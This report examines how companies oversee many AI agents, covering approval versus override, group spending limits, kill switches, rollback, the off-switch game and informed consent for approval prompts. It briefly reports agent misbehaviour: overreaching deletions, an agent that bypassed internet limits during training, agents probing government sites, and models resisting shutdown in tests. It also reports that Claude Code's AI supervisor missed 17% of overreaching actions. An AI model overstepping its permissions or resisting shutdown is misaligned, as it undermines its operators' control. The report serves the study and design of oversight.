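| Delete patient records that have no backup | Consent | Nobody can restore them |
| Raise an agent's spending limit | Consent | It affects every later order |
| Switch off part of the action log | Consent | It makes every later mistake harder to notice |
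| Choose which patients to see first in a staff shortage | Consent | People disagree about what is fair |

Several entries would change if the company changed its arrangements. It could try new booking software at one clinic for a day and rely on override there, then ask the manager once before installing it everywhere. If it had a tested backup, it might not need her approval to delete old records either.

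Pausing an agent can rely on override because the agent may keep doing harm while someone waits for consent. If it is placing a wrong order every minute, waiting ten minutes for the manager means ten more bad orders. But a pause can also do harm, for example if the agent was about to reorder anaesthetic, so the manager should find out about it at once.

Pan's banking examples fit the same pattern. He suggests that a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may call for human judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. A bank can reverse a loan rejection the next day, but the applicant may already have lost the house, and the bank may never learn that the rejection was a mistake.

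### When small actions add up

Sorting actions one at a time misses the harm that many of them do together. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns that the biggest financial risk will probably come from an agent that does exactly what it is allowed to do. The project page *DIR Governance* gives the example of an agent that aims to keep customers and can offer discounts of up to 15%. If it offers everyone 14.9%, it never breaks its limit, but after hundreds of sales the business no longer makes a profit.

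Reversible actions can also combine into an irreversible one. For example, three agents might each delete one of a clinic's three copies of an old patient file to save space. Each deletion may look safe because the agent saw another copy when it checked, but after all three, the file can't be restored.

The company can also run out of time to undo mistakes. If the manager needs five minutes to cancel an order and the supplier accepts cancellations for two hours, she can cancel 24 orders, which is plenty on a normal day. But if a wrong unit in the stock database leads 1,000 agents to place one bad order each, she can cancel only 2.4% of them. Even if the company recovers 95% of the loss from an isolated bad order, it would recover only about 2% of the total loss here. Estimates of m and s from isolated mistakes are therefore far too optimistic when many agents make the same mistake at once.

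Limits therefore have to cover the group as well as each action. If 1,000 agents can each place a 500-euro order every hour and the manager checks every eight hours, they can spend 4 million euros between checks without breaking the limit on single orders. If the company can afford to lose 20,000 euros before she notices, the agents' combined spending should be limited to that amount every eight hours. Once they reach the limit, they can send her one request about the total instead of one for each further order, which also takes less of her attention.

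The clinic company should count actions by what they affect, such as a supplier, a patient or a database, and not only by which agent took them. If each agent has its own allowance, an orchestrator can double the total by starting twice as many agents. With a shared allowance, though, useful orders have to wait once the agents have used it up, so the company could set some of it aside for anaesthetic and other urgent supplies.

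### How existing schemes sort decisions

Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" required the user's active supervision. Operator refused some high-risk tasks.

Watch mode raises the chance of noticing a mistake in time, but it takes up a person's whole attention. It therefore suits one person overseeing one agent and would be no use to someone supervising a thousand. Refusal suits actions that remain too risky even after careful review.

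Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions differently, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Tools that only read or search run freely, along with actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set. The agent may also edit files inside its project, because the project's version history lets the user review the changes. An AI supervisor examines everything else, including shell commands and changes to files elsewhere. It applies more than 20 default rules, in four groups:

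- Destroying data or sending it out, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk.
- Weakening security, such as switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Trusting something without good reason, such as running code from an outside source.
- Bypassing review or affecting other people, such as changing a shared system or stopping a job that the agent did not start.

These groups largely overlap with reversibility, people affected and wider powers. The rules make exceptions for routine cases, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. The user can also authorise an action the rules would otherwise block, but only by clearly asking for it. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent set out to delete the copies on a shared server. The AI supervisor is designed to block such a deletion, since the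 user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When the system blocks an action, it first tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer way to do the task, which avoids many requests to the user. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask.

The weak point is deciding what an earlier approval covers. Anthropic tested the AI supervisor on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the supervisor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as already approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not include permission to overwrite the project's history. Payment systems can avoid some of this ambiguity. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs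 are tying each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account, so an agent cannot alter the payment afterwards.

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for financial companies with banks and technology firms, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers actions such as payments, trading orders, credit approvals, regulatory reports and insurance claims, according to Fintech News Singapore. In its announcement, which appears in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), the authority says the framework is needed because agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice.

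SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the checkpoint first confirms which agent is acting, then compares the proposed action with the institution's rules. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed under observation. Each decision is recorded in a log that nobody can secretly alter.

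Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors that influence the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money, how severely customers are affected, regulatory sensitivity, and whether the action is new or unusual. Boksic is promoting a monitoring product, but the list is useful because it includes novelty. An unusual action is more likely to be a mistake, and the institution has less experience for estimating p. According to Boksic, SAFR also criticises current escalation methods, which may be just an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record of the answer.

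The three schemes use similar outcomes under different names:

| Outcome | Operator | Claude Code auto mode | SAFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Routine steps | Actions that the rules or the AI supervisor allow | Auto-execute |
| Proceed with closer monitoring | Watch mode | No separate category | Observe |
| Wait for a person | Confirmation | After repeated blocks | Escalate |
| Do not proceed | Refusal | Block, with a chance to find a safer way | Deny |

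Neither Claude Code's four groups nor SAFR's five factors cover choices on which people disagree. A bank's agent could follow every credit rule and still apply a policy that many customers consider unfair. Both schemes can partly address the aggregation problem. Claude Code's AI supervisor treats a chain of linked commands as a single action, and Boksic notes that SAFR's rules can include limits on exposure, the total amount a bank has at risk. Those limits would work as group limits only if an institution applied them across all its agents.

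A separate Singapore framework for agents in any industry recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so each bank has to set its own thresholds.

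### Where the rule breaks down

The hardest quantity to estimate is usually p. For the retailer's irrecoverable payment, with a catch rate of 50%, asking is worth up to $5 if p is 0.1% and up to $250 if p is 5%. If asking costs $2, the retailer should ask in either case. If it costs $50, the decision depends on p, which the retailer may not know.

Past performance helps only a little in estimating p. If staff have carefully checked 300 payments and found nothing wrong, p could still be as high as 1%. A new kind of action has no history, and an update to the agents can make the old record misleading. Deliberate attacks are a worse problem, because someone who plants instructions in a web page or document that agents will read may target unchecked actions, making them more dangerous than you would expect from their record.

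Averages can also hide the risk of a disastrous loss. A 2% chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $200 million both average out to a loss of $200, but only the larger loss could bankrupt the retailer. It needs to cap the loss that agents can risk without consent, however unlikely that loss seems.

The rule also leaves out good actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses. If the reviewer refuses 1% of useful price changes and each is worth $500, that adds about $5 to the cost of every request. But a review may also have benefits besides catching mistakes. Pan argues that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even when people rarely intervene. He wants banks to collect evidence on which checkpoints catch serious problems and which only cause delay, and to revisit the checkpoints as agents take on new tasks.

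The clinic company can put a cost on 4,000 unwanted boxes of gloves, but it can't sensibly price a patient's death or the exposure of someone's medical history. With a very large L, the agents would ask in most cases, but for any finite L they would still go ahead without asking if the probability was low enough. The company may instead decide that its agents must never take certain actions without a person's consent, and the law requires a person's involvement in some decisions regardless of the calculation.

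## What makes an override cheap?

A company that makes override cheaper can rely on it for more decisions. Under the rule for when agents should ask first, it can do this by raising the chance that somebody notices a mistake in time, recovering more of the loss, or making the repair less expensive. Stock-trading firms, whose programs also act too fast for people to follow, were working on this problem before anyone supervised AI agents. One of these firms also had a well-documented case of an expensive override.

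### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost control of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last one, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That morning's orders activated the old code, which kept sending smaller orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled.

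From 212 customer orders, the program made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million on them, or roughly $10 million for every minute the program ran. Almost every part of the override went badly:

| Part of the override | What happened at Knight |
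|---|---|
| Noticing | Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but nobody acted on them |
| Deciding | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and looked for the cause while it kept trading |
| Acting | Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved strangely |
| Repairing | Staff removed the new software from the seven correct servers, which activated the old code there too |

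Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the episode, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

### Noticing and deciding

Knight had not designed the 97 emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. An alarm is useful only if someone is responsible for responding to it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers firms that trade by algorithm, requires alerts within five seconds of an event and a process for acting on them. It also requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor the trading.

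Tying alarms to group measures reduces false alarms. Suppose an alarm goes off needlessly on one day in 100. If each of the clinic company's 1,000 ordering agents has its own alarm, the manager gets about ten false alarms a day and will soon ignore them. A single alarm on the agents' combined spending would give her a false alarm about every three months. It would miss a small mistake by one agent but catch mistakes that grow with the number of agents.

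The company can also make the decision in advance. For example, if spending on any product reaches three times its usual daily total, whoever is on duty pauses orders for that product and then looks for the cause. Knight's staff looked for the cause before stopping. That makes sense when a stop is expensive and the harm is growing slowly, but Knight's losses were growing by the second.

### Stops of different sizes

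If the only stop available is one that switches everything off, a supervisor will hesitate to use it. The clinic company could have four:

| Scope | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Cancel an order for 4,000 boxes of gloves | The agent places it again |
| One agent | Pause agent 27 | Other agents finish work that it handed them |
| One task group | Pause all agents that order gloves | A shared database error also affects other orders |
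| Everything | Pause every agent | A clinic runs out of anaesthetic |

EU trading rules require a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a firm can combine switches and procedures instead of having one button for all its systems, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them. For example, the software described in CQG's *Emergency Controls* lets users cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, among other categories.

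The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member is technically unable to do so itself. The clinic company could make a similar arrangement with its bank and main suppliers, so that it could put its orders on hold by phone even if its own systems had failed.

A manager can stop an agent without its cooperation by withdrawing its credentials (the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems). Once a supplier rejects agent 27's login, agent 27 can't order from that supplier, even if it never received the instruction to pause. But if all the ordering agents share one login, the manager can't cut off one without cutting off the rest. The company can also set credentials to expire every hour unless it renews them, so that an agent everyone has forgotten eventually loses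 access.

None of these stops reverses what has already happened. A kill function affects only unfilled orders. It could have ended Knight's trading sooner, but Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

### Limits that trip by themselves

The harm done before a stop takes effect is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time people need to notice, decide and act. If faulty agents spend 1,000 euros a minute and the manager needs 12 minutes to stop them, they spend 12,000 euros first. She can rarely respond in less than a few minutes, but software can cap their spending rate or stop them within seconds.

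Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. If the position had grown at an even pace, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and lagged under the heavy volume. The EU rules require firms to test their controls every year with twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

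Those rules also require automatic blocks on orders that are too large or too far from the expected price. If a trading strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member re-enables it. A limit like this turns override into something closer to consent, because once it trips, the agents no longer continue by default and need the supervisor's approval to resume.

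Staged release limits the harm by starting small. The EU rules require a firm to cap the number of products a trading algorithm trades, the value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it uses before putting it into use. But a stage has to be long enough to reveal a fault. If a new ordering agent gets one order in 100 wrong, ten orders at one clinic have only about a 10% chance of including a mistake. Knight also installed its software in stages from 27 July, but the customer programme it was for did not begin until 1 August, so the stages gave no warning.

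The broadest automatic limits stop a whole market. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during most of the trading day halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Before 2020, market-wide halts had happened only once, in 1997 (von Althann, Alessi and colleagues, *2020 hindsight*, 2020). Falls of 7% then triggered four halts in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The exchanges and their industry advisers reviewed those halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The SEC made the rules permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

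A study of the 2020 trading halts found little sign of traders rushing to sell as a halt approached, which could have triggered it. The World Federation of Exchanges describes the study in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to Global Trading, traders tended to hold back just before a halt, and market conditions generally improved afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how far the market would have calmed down by itself. Still, the halts show that a large, fast system can stop automatically and restart the same day.

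### Why a collective is harder to stop

A pause can interrupt several agents partway through a joint task. Suppose two agents are recording the transfer of 200 doses of anaesthetic between clinics. One has subtracted the doses from the first clinic's stock, but the manager pauses both agents before the other can add them to the second clinic's. The records are now 200 doses short, and a third agent may order replacements. The company can avoid this by treating the two steps as a unit, so that a pause either lets both finish or cancels both.

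Agents may also restart one another. An orchestrator that gets no answer from a paused agent may treat it as crashed and start a replacement. If the manager pauses ten agents a minute and orchestrators start ten new ones, the number of running agents never falls. A stop therefore has to reach the agents and programs that can start others before it reaches the rest, and the system has to record the pause as deliberate.

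The restart carries risks too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns of duplicate side effects, where an agent repeats an action after a restart, such as a payment it had already made. Instructions may also be out of date by the time the agents resume. If a manager pauses the ordering agents on Monday and staff then buy everything by phone, the agents may still carry out Monday's shopping list when they resume on Thursday.

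Stopping is safe only if the group has a safe resting state, a condition it can stay in for a while without doing harm. A drone cannot just stop in mid-air. The EU rules require a trading firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions the algorithms leave behind. For the clinic company, a safe resting state might be one in which regular anaesthetic deliveries continue and staff order everything else themselves. That state is safe only for a limited time. If the clinics have three days' worth of some other essential drug and delivery takes one day, somebody has to order more within two days of the pause.

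### When stepping in too early makes things worse

After giving a command to a group of robots, a person may get better results by leaving the group alone until it has settled. Swarm researchers call this neglect benevolence. Fan-out formulas don't account for it, because they assume that a robot's work gets worse the longer a person ignores it.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots in search of 40 targets. Each robot misread the commanded direction slightly, then corrected itself by averaging its direction with its neighbours'. Each new command introduced new errors, so the averaging had to start again. In some sessions, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and the robots' positions took another 10 to reach the screen. Other sessions had the same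 delays, but the screen also predicted where the robots would be.

| Average per session | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| How well connected the swarm was | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what a command had done before they gave another, and the swarm held together better. But people still found the most targets with no delay, so the experiment does not show that frequent commands lead to worse results overall. The third column is more encouraging because people who had a prediction gave about a third fewer commands than with no delay, and the number of targets they found was not significantly different.

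*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of simple mathematical systems and gave a method for calculating the best moment to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to that moment, and that suitable displays help. In a simulation in *Controlling the Swarm* (2026), a program that steered a swarm's leaders only 71% of the time used 13% less control effort than one that steered constantly. It met its target of a 95% success rate, but with 60 runs the comparison of reliability is only suggestive.

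Nobody appears to have tested neglect benevolence on office agents, but the mechanism could easily apply to them. If an orchestrator needs 20 minutes to divide up work after a change of plan, and the manager changes the plan every 15 minutes, the orchestrator will never finish. She should let it finish if the worst the agents can do meanwhile is waste time. If they are sending patients' records to strangers, she should stop them at once. Neglect benevolence is a reason to space out new instructions, but it does not justify delaying a stop while agents do lasting harm.

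### Undoing what agents have done

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than a proposal for it, just as tasting a cake tells you more than reading the recipe. They built a system that carries out an agent's action and then lets a person keep or undo the result. It can undo changes in two ways:

- With reversal, a language model writes an opposite action for each action, and the system tries out the pair on a small copy first.
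- With versioning, the system keeps the earlier state. A database, for instance, treats a change as provisional until the user accepts it.

Versioning guarantees that the old state can be restored, but other users may have to wait until the first one decides whether to keep the change. With 1,000 agents sharing a stock database, that could delay a lot of work. Reversal lets everyone keep working, but the language model may write an undo action that doesn't work. For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues limit the agent's access, for example by letting it read emails but not send them.

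A company cannot restore the outside world to an earlier state, so it can only compensate, for example by returning the gloves and paying the supplier's fee. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to do this for long tasks by giving each step a compensating step and running these in reverse order if the task fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, using a log of what they did instead of asking a language model to work out the repair. *POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, in which a separate agent keeps a list of actions and undoes them when necessary. Only 27 of the 435 works on long-running agents that *Always-On Agents* covers include any way of rolling back actions.

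In a collective, other agents may build on a mistake before the manager notices it. If each action leads to two more within an hour, she has one action to undo if she notices immediately and 63 if she notices after five hours. Better alarms therefore also reduce the number of actions she has to undo.

Undoing a change can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested three ways to restore a file that an agent had edited, including cases where somebody else had changed it since. Putting back the saved copy erased the other person's work. Restoring the file only if nobody else had changed it protected that work but left the agent's mistake in place. Merging the changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Similarly, in a database, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that somebody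 had added later, even though everything then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and permission to write it back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, 115 were in the least reversible one. These are draft ratings by a small company, and they may be too optimistic. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he rated 67 tools as less reversible than in the draft and six as more reversible.

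### Would agents accept being stopped?

Credentials and automatic limits work whether or not an agent accepts them, but stopping an agent takes less effort if it has no reason to avoid being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to show when an agent would gain by letting a person stop it.

Let U be the value of an action to the person. The agent wants what the person wants but does not know U exactly. It can act at once, which is worth the average of U, written E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person decide. If the person stops it exactly when U is negative, letting her decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

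E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The agent therefore never loses by leaving the choice to the manager, and it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Suppose a bulk purchase has a 60% chance of saving 1,000 euros and a 40% chance of losing 1,000. Acting at once is worth 200 euros on average, but letting the manager decide is worth 600, because she prevents the loss. If the agent is certain that the purchase is good, it gains nothing from her judgement.

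The result also depends on how good her judgement is. If she stops only 13.6% of the bad purchases, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, leaving the choice to her is still worth about 254 euros. If she also stops 10% of the good ones, it is worth only 194 euros, and the agent would do better to ignore her. The game also assumes that waiting does no harm and that the agent's uncertainty is well founded. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that an agent with a mistaken model of what people value may have no incentive to accept a stop. Developers do not train today's agents to play this game, and some AI models have resisted being shut down in tests, so a company should not count on agents agreeing to stop.

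An agent that learns from experience may learn from being interrupted. If the manager always interrupts a delivery robot near the stairs, it may learn to avoid the stairs or the manager. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) gives conditions under which interruptions do not change what a single agent eventually learns to do.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) extended the problem to groups in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Interrupting one agent changes the results that the others see. Suppose the manager often pauses the agent that books storage. Deliveries then have nowhere to go, so an ordering agent learns that bulk orders turn out badly, even though its orders were sensible and nobody interrupted it. El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions still leave agents able to try every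 action, and that how often people interrupt does not affect how an agent updates its estimates.

They gave conditions that achieve this when every agent can see what all the others do. When each agent sees only its own actions, those conditions are not enough, and the agents also need a signal that an interruption has occurred so that they can leave those experiences out of their learning. The proofs cover simpler learning programs than today's agents, which do most of their learning before a company buys them. The advice still applies to agents that keep notes on past work and to developers who train on records of that work. Logs should mark every pause, including the logs of agents that were only indirectly affected.

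### The human price of stopping

Stopping agents reduces output, can cause a missed deadline, and may get the person who stopped them blamed if nothing was wrong. Suppose a stop costs the clinic company 2,000 euros and might prevent 100,000 euros of harm. The manager should then stop the agents whenever the chance of harm is above 2%. But if she expects to be blamed for a needless stop, and dreads that as much as losing 20,000 euros, she will wait until the chance is above 18%.

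A smaller stop barely helps the operator, because most of what she fears is the blame. Even if the stop cost only 200 euros, she would wait until the chance that it was needed reached about 17%. If nobody blamed her for a needless stop, she would use it at any chance above 0.2%. Smaller stops therefore save the most in companies that also treat a needless stop as a normal part of the job.

Toyota's car factories are the best-known attempt to do both. In *The Toyota Way* (2004), Jeffrey Liker describes how a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader while the line keeps moving. If the two of them cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, only that section of the line stops. A small stock of cars between sections lets the others keep working for a few minutes. Managers expect workers to pull the cord, so nobody is seen as a nuisance for pulling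 it once.

The clinic company could copy the short delay for most faults, but not for a payment that goes out in a second. It could also give the power to stop agents to someone whose targets do not depend on the agents' output. The EU trading rules are similar in that the independent risk team must not report to the trader it monitors and must be able to challenge that trader.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026, which followed the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents, were much larger. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Both measures applied only to particular kinds of training.

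On 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) instead links the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

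OpenAI could therefore stop just the one run, and it did that first. Stopping one run is enough if the fault is confined to it, but other runs may have had the same weakness. If OpenAI had known which runs shared the failed safeguard, it could have paused only those. Without that knowledge, the wider pause was safer, even though it probably also stopped harmless work.

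## What would informed consent to an agent's decision require?

Some actions should wait for a person's approval no matter how easy override becomes. Nobody can restore a deleted patient record that has no backup, so the clinic company's manager has to consider the deletion beforehand. Her approval protects patients only if she understands what she is agreeing to and could refuse. Bioethicists have worked on the same problem in hospitals since the 1970s, and their conditions for valid consent are a useful test of an approval prompt.

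### Five conditions from medicine

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of "informed consent" in medicine. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person who understands a proposal and is free of others' control deliberately permits it. The other is effective consent, an approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. An adult who signs without reading gives only effective consent. A 15-year-old who understands and freely accepts a treatment gives autonomous authorisation, but not effective consent if the law considers her too young to approve it.

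A yes in an approval log is effective consent. It shows that the company's rules allowed the action, but not that anybody understood it.

Beauchamp and Faden's (1995) encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* warns against standards that are too strict or too weak. Nobody could meet a standard of full disclosure and complete understanding, while one that requires only a signature has no moral significance. The article cites a 1982 survey that asked US doctors what informed consent meant. Only 26% mentioned the patient's permission or agreement, and most seemed to think of consent as explaining the treatment. Software designers make a similar mistake if they assume that showing someone a command is enough for informed consent.

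Bioethicists often divide consent into the five parts below. The list helps to find what is missing, though Beauchamp and Faden point out that it is not a definition. Suppose the clinics' booking database is nearly full, and a maintenance agent sends the manager this prompt: "Run archive_cleanup.py? Yes / No / Don't ask again."

| Condition | What it requires | How the prompt does |
|---|---|---|
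| Competence | The person is able to understand and decide this kind of question | It goes to whoever is on duty |
| Disclosure | She receives the information that matters to the choice | It names a program but not what the program will delete |
| Understanding | She grasps that information | It gives her nothing to grasp and checks nothing |
| Voluntariness | Nobody else controls her decision | It offers a "no" but does not mention what happens then |
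| Authorisation | She knows that her yes permits the action | "Don't ask again" also permits later runs she has not considered |

The prompt clearly fails on disclosure, and a manager who has only the prompt to go on cannot understand the action either. It might pass on the other three, depending on the person and the company. She may be competent to judge a glove order but not a database script, while a technician who understands the script may have no authority to approve it. The technician could explain the request and leave the decision to her. She is also less free to refuse if the company rates her on how fast she clears the queue, or if the agent keeps rewording the request until she agrees.

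The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for disclosure. Doctors may have to tell patients what their profession usually discloses, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. An approval prompt that shows only the command is closest to the professional standard, since programmers are used to reading commands. The reasonable-person standard suits a supervisor better because it leaves out technical detail but includes any risk that could change her answer.

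Silence can count as consent. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has agreed, because both know what the silence means. But if a request is approved automatically after an hour while the manager is in a meeting, she has not agreed.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a patient decides about her own body, while the manager decides on behalf of a company. Some philosophers think a patient's consent is valid if she had a fair chance to understand, even if she didn't take it. That may settle whether the doctor treated her wrongly. But the clinic company wants to keep its records, and they are gone whether or not the manager had a fair chance to read the prompt, so the company needs her to understand it.

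### Rewriting the prompt

A better prompt for the same program might look like this:

| Part of the request | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete the records of 6,200 patients who have not visited for ten years |
| Purpose | Free space in the booking database, which will be full in 12 days |
| People affected | Those patients, and any dentist who treats them in future |
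| Worst plausible result | A patient returns, and the dentist cannot see that she is allergic to an anaesthetic |
| What cannot be undone | The whole deletion, because no backup includes these records |
| Alternatives | Rent more storage for 40 euros a month, or move the records to an archive, which takes two days |
| If you refuse | The records stay, bookings continue, and the agent asks which alternative you prefer |
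| What a yes covers | This deletion, today only |

Most managers who read this would refuse and pay the 40 euros. The script is the same, but the short prompt made a bad choice look like routine maintenance. The line about refusal also matters, because a manager who thinks refusing will shut down the booking system may feel she has no choice.

The longer prompt takes about half a minute to read, so the manager can give informed consent only if the company limits these prompts to the few actions that need it.

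As with summaries, the agent should not fill in every line, because it may be mistaken. Ordinary software can count the records and check for a backup, and someone other than the agent can describe the worst result. Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from the AI supervisor that checks Claude Code's actions, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, and people may need similar protection. Beauchamp and Faden include the doctor's recommendation among the parts of consent. But a recommendation that comes first can anchor the reader, so the prompt could show the agent's preference only after the manager has looked at the alternatives.

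Even good disclosure does not guarantee understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people in clinical trials do not appreciate that the trial is meant to produce knowledge and may not benefit them, even after a plain explanation. The company could require the manager to type in the number of patients before the approval takes effect. That would stop someone who had not read the prompt, but not someone who had misunderstood it. The company would have to test the new prompt with planted harmful requests to find out whether it helps managers catch more of them.

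### Should people approve actions or plans?

A patient consents to an operation as a whole rather than to each cut. Claude Code can request approval for a task's plan or for a single action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the requests for single actions.

The difference suggests that people look at plans more closely than at permission requests, since someone who approves by reflex would not reject four in ten. A plan also shows the purpose of each step, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. It usually arrives before the work starts, when the task is still fresh in their mind, whereas a permission request may interrupt them an hour later with one command out of context.

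But the figures do not prove that users scrutinise plans more closely, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single step, whether it appears in a plan or by itself. The chance of objecting to at least one of 16 steps is

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

A 16-step plan would therefore produce the whole difference even if users examined each step no more closely. This is only a possible explanation, because real objections are not independent and the average length of the plans is unknown.

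People may also reject a plan for harmless reasons. Sending back a plan is a normal way to ask for a different design, whereas someone who refuses a single command usually has to think of another way to get the task done. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful or have harder tasks. Rejection rates therefore don't show how often people catch harmful steps. A researcher could measure this by putting the same harmful step into a plan for half the users and into a permission request for the rest, then counting how many in each group stop it.

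Approving plans takes fewer decisions than approving individual actions, but the agent may depart from the plan afterwards. Software can reduce this risk by comparing each action with the approved plan and asking again when the action isn't in it. If the manager approved a plan to move old records to an archive, an attempt to delete them would trigger a new request. This check doesn't work if the plan is only "tidy the database", because that is too vague to compare actions against. Steps that nobody can undo should probably have their own prompt even if the plan mentions them, because a manager can easily overlook one dangerous line among fifteen sensible ones.

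### What an earlier yes covers

In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient in Minnesota agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on it instead. The state's supreme court held that he needed her consent for the left ear, even though he was trying to help and had permission for a very similar operation.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, Claude Code's AI supervisor had misjudged what the user's earlier approval covered. Sometimes the user's request was vague, and sometimes the user had approved a similar action once before. The test produced only nine misses, too few to show how common each error is. Anthropic tried rewording the supervisor's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A company can also make the approval itself more precise.

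Precision matters most for standing consent, which covers actions that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's cases suggest what such a consent should contain.

A request for consent should name the actions and what they apply to. One user told an agent to cancel "my job", a task running on a shared computer system. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to somebody else. Naming only the tool is not precise enough. Many Claude Code users have a rule that lets the agent run Python programs without asking, and an agent that can write its own programs can do almost anything under that rule.

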